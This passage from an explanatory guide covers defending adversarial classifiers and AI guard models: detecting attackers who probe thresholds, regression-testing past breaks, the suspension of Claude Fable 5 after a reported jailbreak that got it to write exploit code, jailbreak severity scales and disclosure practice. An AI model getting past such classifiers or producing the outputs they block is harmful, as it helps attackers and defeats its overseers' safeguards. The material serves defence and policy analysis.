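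Checking only the upper band would miss the worst failures, because a very successful disguise makes the classifier confident that a post is harmless and so puts it in the lower band. A platform could spread the 250 hours over a month, but it would then notice a new attack more slowly. It could also have a classifier that is more expensive to run reread a large random sample overnight and send the suspicious posts to reviewers, who would still miss any disguise that fools both classifiers.

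Banks eventually learn about many missed frauds when cardholders dispute the charges. They don't get this feedback on payments they block, because there is no charge to dispute. They can usually find out whether a blocked payment was genuine by asking the customer to confirm it.

### Spotting someone who is searching

An attacker who sees only "blocked" or "allowed" will often keep changing an input until it passes and then stop. Such inputs tend to score just below the threshold, so an unusual number of scores there can reveal an attack before anyone complains. If 1,000 inputs an hour normally score in that range and they arrive independently, the standard deviation is about 32, and an hour with 1,150 would be very unlikely by chance. Real traffic varies more than this, so the operator should set the alarm level using its own past traffic. The check will miss attackers who prepare their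 inputs on a substitute model and submit ones that score far below the threshold.

The order of events is often more informative than their total number. An account that submits four versions of a post with steadily falling scores is probably testing the classifier, even if each version looks innocent on its own. In Ant's payment records, fraudsters often returned to the same merchant within five minutes of a rejection, so a bank could briefly hold such retries with little inconvenience to most customers.

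Query limits and sparse feedback slow an attacker who has a small chance of success per try and so needs many tries. The operator can withhold scores, avoid naming the feature that triggered a block and process some removals in batches so that the attacker can't tell which change mattered. The operator of a chatbot can hide less, because users see at once whether it has answered.

Acting on accounts as well as inputs also lets an operator wait for more evidence. If errors are independent, the bank customer in the section on error budgets, who makes 500 payments a year, has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm but only a 1.4% chance of three or more. The real chance of three or more is probably higher because people with unusual habits, such as frequent travellers, tend to trigger false alarms repeatedly.

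The operator needs to give these people in particular a way to appeal to a human reviewer who can restore a post, a payment or an account. Appeals also reveal false alarms, but they are a poor way to count them. Suppose a platform removes 20,000 posts, half of them wrongly, and 400 of the affected users appeal and win. Successful appeals are then 2% of removals, although 50% were wrong. To measure the error rate, reviewers have to check a random sample of removals, ideally without seeing the classifier's verdict first.

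### Turning a break into a test

Once someone has broken the classifier, a quick rule that blocks the exact input buys time but seldom stops variations on it. A lasting repair takes more steps:

1. Save the input, the classifier's version and score, the threshold and any earlier steps in the conversation or payment history, so that engineers can reproduce the break.
2. Search past traffic for the same method. This shows whether others have used it and how much harm they did.
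3. Generate variations on the break, and collect harmless inputs that resemble them. Use some of each for training and keep the rest for testing.
4. Retrain, then compare the old and new versions at the same false positive rate on the variations set aside, the harmless look-alikes and ordinary traffic.
5. Attack the new version afresh, with knowledge of the repair.
6. Add the break to a regression test, a fixed collection of past failures that every later version must pass before release.

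The collection should keep old breaks even when attackers seem to have abandoned them. In Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spam game, words that had stopped working for the spammer became useful again after the filter retrained. A guard model's developer can also add the techniques covered by FAR.AI's Minimal Standard to the collection.

Passing a regression test shows only that old failures haven't returned. If engineers train on every example in the test, passing it doesn't show whether the classifier has learned to recognise an attack method or has memorised the examples.

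### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported bypass took a leading model off the market for 19 days. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. It released Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the US government learned of this, it issued an export control order on June 12 that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic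 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

Anthropic disputed the order the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the bypass as narrow, consisting essentially of asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic also said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company argued that recalling models over one narrow bypass would essentially halt new releases across the industry. That seems right if "narrow" is accurate, since AISI found far broader jailbreaks in every system it tested.

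Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with other models. In its tests, several less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new. But they don't establish the technique's limits, which would also require testing it on flaws that weaker models can't find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its public account describes no such test.

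The exploit code also complicates the claim that the bypass involved only routine defensive work. Anthropic's first statement did not mention the code. Anthropic's later description of Fable's safeguards lists exploit development as "high-risk dual use", a category it intends the classifiers to block. The demonstration may have been trivial, but the classifiers let through a kind of output they were supposed to stop.

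### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases may produce information too vague to help an attacker. It also acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

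The additional false alarms probably arise because the classifier has to recognise requests to find flaws in code, which programmers send the model all day. Anthropic had already set the classifier's threshold low enough to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, a precaution it calls a "safety margin". It gives no figure for the additional false alarms. On a service with ten million coding requests a day, each rise of 0.1 percentage points in the false-alarm rate would interrupt another 10,000 requests.

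When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that reproduced both the vulnerabilities and the exploit in Anthropic's tests. A person who repeats the Amazon technique could therefore get much the same answer from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards block the request. This fits Anthropic's view that the output was harmless, but the 99% figure then measures how well the company protects Fable's capabilities and is weak evidence of whether users can still obtain the output.

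The evidence for the main claims comes from different places:

| Claim | Who supports it |
| --- | --- |
| The suspension and the return on July 1 | Anthropic and several outside accounts |
| The Commerce Department lifted the controls | Anthropic, Free Press Journal |
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic's own tests |
| The new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts | Anthropic's own tests |
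| Government testers consider the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic's account of their view |
| Fable 5 has no known universal jailbreak | Anthropic in June; FAR.AI found none in separate tests published in July |

The outside accounts confirm the sequence of events much better than they confirm the technical claims. One of them, *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the order to the Commerce Department. The testers in the fifth row work for that department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FAR.AI's result, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, covers only its fixed set of attacks and doesn't concern the Amazon technique.

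To study and counter jailbreaks, Anthropic required 30-day retention of customers' data for Fable 5, a policy that it says hurts its relations with customers. An operator that deletes all data immediately protects users' privacy better but can't search past traffic for a newly discovered attack.

### Rating how serious a break is

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about severity, and the industry had no common scale for rating it. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for cybersecurity. The draft is open for comment until December 21, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

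The framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the ends of each scale:

| | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
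| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model throughout | A novice can use it to run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the other two factors measure likelihood. The framework adds severity and likelihood to get a rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets a minimum and a maximum for that rating. A jailbreak that offers attackers nothing new therefore can't get a high rating just because it is easy to use. A score of 0 means that ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with the problem, not that the developer can ignore it.

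In a hypothetical break, a researcher spends three weeks with an ordinary paid account and gets a model to find serious flaws in router software. No other available model can find these flaws, but the jailbroken model finds fewer of them than it would without safeguards. The method works on several brands of router but on nothing else. The user has to correct the model every few steps.

| | When found | After someone publishes an automated script | After a free model can do the same |
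| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Severity, out of 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Likelihood, out of 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The scores of 1 and 2 are judgements, and another assessor might reasonably give the first capability gain a 1. News accounts of the framework don't give the boundaries between the final ratings. Even so, the scores give the developer reason to hurry once the script is public, because likelihood triples overnight. When a free model can do the same, the ceiling on capability gain keeps the rating low, even though the script still works.

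Measuring a jailbreak's severity against the best available alternative helps a developer decide what to fix first. But if one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models become less serious on this scale. Each developer can then correctly rate its own breaks as minor while the total danger grows.

Anthropic had published a similar draft, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, after Fable's return. It has five levels, each several times more serious than the last. Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021 would have scored highly, but would now score zero because every scanner can detect the flaw. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it.

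Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would also score zero for capability gain, which would end the assessment. A scale that rates a company's own incident as merely informational needs to be tested by people with no stake in the result. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to try its version of the scale on different jailbreaks.

Operators of moderation and fraud classifiers would have to adapt either scale, but the underlying questions still apply. A bank could replace capability gain with the money a criminal can take per account, and scope with the number of payment types affected.

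### Getting a report to the developer

Someone who finds a serious jailbreak may have no way to report it to the developer. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) criticise developers for missing reporting routes, broad non-disclosure agreements and secret grading. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak that had produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

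OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and sign an agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from discussing jailbreaks, even resolved ones, without its consent. It is unclear whether someone who finds an attack that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. The companies also grade the reports themselves by unpublished criteria, even though a high grade would embarrass them.

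Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has an interest in a larger role for outsiders. The article's account of how companies respond also relies heavily on his and Barton-Cooper's experience. Still, anyone can check the programme terms, and Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 shows that broad secrecy isn't necessary. Anthropic accepts reports there from anyone without requiring a non-disclosure agreement, lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing, and allows them to notify other developers, but it doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the channel because of the pressure that followed the suspension.

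Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They can both be right, since a quick patch may stop the reported class without fixing the underlying weakness. Publishing details of a patched jailbreak may therefore help someone find a variation that still works, whereas a security researcher can usually publish a software flaw once users have installed the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept secrecy for full prompts and harmful outputs, but want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They also want the agreements to let researchers notify governments and report a jailbreak to every developer whose models it affects.

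They also propose an independent clearinghouse, modeled on CERT/CC, that would grade reports, notify every affected developer and publish how long repairs take. CERT/CC has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes an agreement that already does part of this. Since March 2025, it has provided for member firms to share vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. Outside researchers and the public can't see how much the members share.

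The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warned in an issue brief against treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as interchangeable. The Fable 5 case shows why the difference matters. The government's order cut off access to the model, but according to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Engineers would need those details to repair a classifier.

### Legal duties in the European Union

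The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions evasion only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article sets no maximum attack success rate, but the provider must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

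Most of the classifiers discussed so far fall outside this duty. Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". A bank's payment fraud detector is not high-risk under that entry, but a model that scores loan applicants is. A separate entry covers AI that a welfare agency uses to decide whether to withdraw someone's benefits, even if the agency is looking for fraud. The annex doesn't list ordinary content moderation.

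The high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028.

Guard models aren't on the list either, but the Act covers the largest language models separately. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025.

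The main law on moderation is the Digital Services Act. Its Article 15 requires online services to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year, though most small companies are exempt. If a service uses automated tools, its report must describe the tools' purposes and safeguards and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Platforms that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language.

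Article 17 of the Act also requires a platform to give the people it blocks a statement of reasons, which must disclose any use of automated tools in the decision. These statements give attackers some feedback, but the article exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, so a platform needn't explain its decisions to most spammers. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain, and the platform can't decide complaints by automated means alone.

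Article 15 of the Digital Services Act doesn't prescribe a formula for accuracy or error. If one post in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate. A platform could also count only the removals it later reversed as errors, which would leave out every harmful post the classifier missed. An informative report would give the catch rate and the false positive rate separately, both estimated from random samples that include unflagged posts.
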